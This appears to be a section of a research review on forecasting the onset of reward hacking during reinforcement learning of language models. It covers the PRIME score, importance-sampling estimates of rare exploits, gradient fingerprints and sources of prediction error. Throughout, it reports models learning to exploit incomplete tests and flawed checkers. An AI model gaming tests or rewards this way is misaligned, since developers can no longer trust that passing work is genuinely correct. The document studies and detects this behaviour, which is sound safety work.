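A developer can also look for warning signs once the larger run has started. In June 2026, Beigi, Jin and Huang proposed one in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME). They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on incomplete tests that it could exploit in three known ways. At each checkpoint, they showed it the same collection of hacks and asked whether each program solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and why. The PRIME score is the share of hacks for which two other language models judged all three answers to be good.

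The score passed 0.35 around step 124, and the exploit rate reached a sustained 25% around step 164, which gives about 40 steps of warning. At a score of 0.55, sustained hacking was about 20 steps away, and at 0.15 it was more than 60 steps away. The score also provided information that the current exploit rate did not. Checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of rollouts but had high scores reached an average of 37% after another 20 steps, while those that already hacked in 15% to 30% of rollouts but had low scores reached only 25%.

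The researchers did not set the 0.35 level as an alarm in advance, so it only describes these runs, although nearby levels gave the same order of events. The warning also became shorter when Beigi and colleagues changed the environment by blocking two of the three exploits. The model's understanding of the remaining exploit then improved only 12 to 17 steps before the model switched to using it.

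The score failed as a measure of current behaviour when the researchers replaced the flawed reward with the true one. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73, a level that would have suggested much more hacking. The score did reflect a remaining vulnerability, though. When the flawed reward returned, sustained hacking resumed after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

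The score can also overpredict hacking because it measures ability more than inclination. The 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3 model had the highest score, 0.82, but hacked in only 48% of rollouts. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.78 and hacked in 65%.

The same study provides a small test of prediction across sizes.

| Qwen2.5 model size | PRIME score | Exploit rate | Log-odds of exploit |
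|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 8% | −2.4 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% | −0.1 |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% | 0.6 |

The log-odds rise by about 1.1 per doubling of model size between the first two sizes and 0.7 between the last two. At 1.1 per doubling, going from 10% to 90% would take about four doublings, so the change is fairly gradual, although Beigi and colleagues call it threshold-like. All the models had the same training budget, so the smallest might also have hacked more in a longer run. Results from three sizes cannot rule out a jump somewhere between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

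### How much warning other signals give

Some other precursors give very early warning, while others are useless. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracks an internal circuit that formed a median of 975 steps before a new ability appeared. A rule based on the training loss gave only 50 steps of warning. The study also trained models that could not acquire the ability, which made it possible to measure false alarms. Studies of reward hacking need similar controls, because a signal that rises in every run is of little use as a warning.

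*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) found that its alarm gave a median warning of zero steps before misbehaviour. Among runs where both the alarm and the misbehaviour crossed their thresholds, the alarm came before the misbehaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses the changes that a model's answers would make to its weights to detect reward hacking. The method recognised hacks from the earliest checkpoints, before hacking became dominant at step 20. This gives time to intervene, but the method does not predict the first exploit because it detects only hacking that has already begun.

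### Estimating exploits that are too rare to see

EleutherAI tried to measure exploits before they appear in ordinary samples. Its method, importance sampling, starts a model's reasoning with text that makes an exploit more likely and then corrects for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. The estimated exploit rate is the average of

E · p(y) / q(y)

where E is 1 if the attempt is an exploit and 0 otherwise, y is the opening text, p(y) is its probability under the model being tested, and q(y) is its probability under the model that supplied it. Suppose an opening has a probability of one in a million under the tested model and one in a hundred under the other, and leads to an exploit half the time. It contributes 0.01 × 0.5 × (0.000001/0.01), or 0.5 in a million, to the estimate.

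To produce natural openings, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS 20B on exploits without any reasoning, then let it reason and used the first few words of its reasoning. They then tracked a second copy as it learned exploits through supervised fine-tuning.

| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
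| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

Through step 15, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. The measured rate at step 1 is uncertain because it is based on only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. The difference could still be decisive, since in a run with a million rollouts the estimate would imply 0.003 exploits and the measured rate about 290. The later estimate of 140% is impossible as a probability and shows how noisy the method can be.

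The method failed early in training because it looked for deliberate cheating. Most early exploits seemed accidental, with ordinary reasoning that happened to produce code the flawed checker accepted. At step 15, the reasoning in 62.5% of the exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". By step 44, this share had fallen to 16.7%.

The trend was more useful than the level, and EleutherAI used it to predict which types of exploit would eventually exceed a rate of 10%. EleutherAI scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen exploit type that exceeded 10% ranks above one that did not. The AUC was 0.90 with data up to about step 5 and 1.00 with data up to about step 14. The average exploit rate passed 10% between steps 44 and 76, so the ranking was perfect roughly 30 to 60 steps earlier.

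This was an easy test, as the researchers acknowledge. Only two of the ten negative cases came from the model trained on exploits, and the other eight came from models trained on unrelated data. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, which, unlike reinforcement learning, guarantees that the model is exposed to exploits.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely a rare behaviour is on each query in a small test set, then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries to the much larger number of queries a model will receive in use. This could help find the riskiest prompts for a starting policy, but the method assumes that later queries resemble the test set, and it does not describe how training would change the model.

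### The direction of each error

The predicted start of hacking can be too late, so that hacking begins before the developer expects it, or too early, so that the developer worries about hacking that begins later or never.

| What goes wrong | Predicted onset |
|---|---|
| The larger model finds an exploit that the small ones never used | Too late |
| The larger model starts with a higher exploit rate than the prediction assumes | Too late |
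| The large run has more rollouts per prompt than the prediction assumes | Usually too late |
| A method for estimating rare exploits misses accidental ones | Too late |
| The larger model learns the honest task faster | Too early |
| The large run uses a lower learning rate than the prediction assumes | Too early |
| Small runs that never hack count as reaching onset at their last step | Too early |
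| A precursor stays high after developers repair the reward | Too early |
| The small runs are badly tuned, or have too few seeds | Either |
| The effect of the training algorithm changes with size | Either |

The training method that works better on a small model may not work better on a larger one. When Yao and colleagues gave an extreme reward for one refusal phrase, GRPO's hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% across model sizes, while DAPO went from much worse than GRPO at 2 billion parameters to slightly better at 8 billion. A developer who tested only the smallest model would have rejected DAPO for a reason that didn't apply to the 8-billion-parameter model. Khatri and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary performance, where methods that look better with little compute can be worse with more.

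Errors can also cancel. If a larger model starts with a higher exploit rate but learns the honest task faster than assumed, the predicted onset of hacking may still be right. Checking the predicted rates of correct answers and hacks separately would reveal the errors.

Predicting the onset of hacking too late is usually more dangerous than predicting it too early, so developers should plan around the early end of the predicted range and keep checking the prediction during the run. Suppose the predicted exploit rate at step 20 is 2%, or about 5 hacks in a batch of 256. If 20 hacks appear instead, the log-odds are about 1.4 higher than predicted. With the log-odds growing by 0.2 per step, the onset would then come about seven steps earlier than predicted, and even earlier if the exploit is also growing faster than expected.
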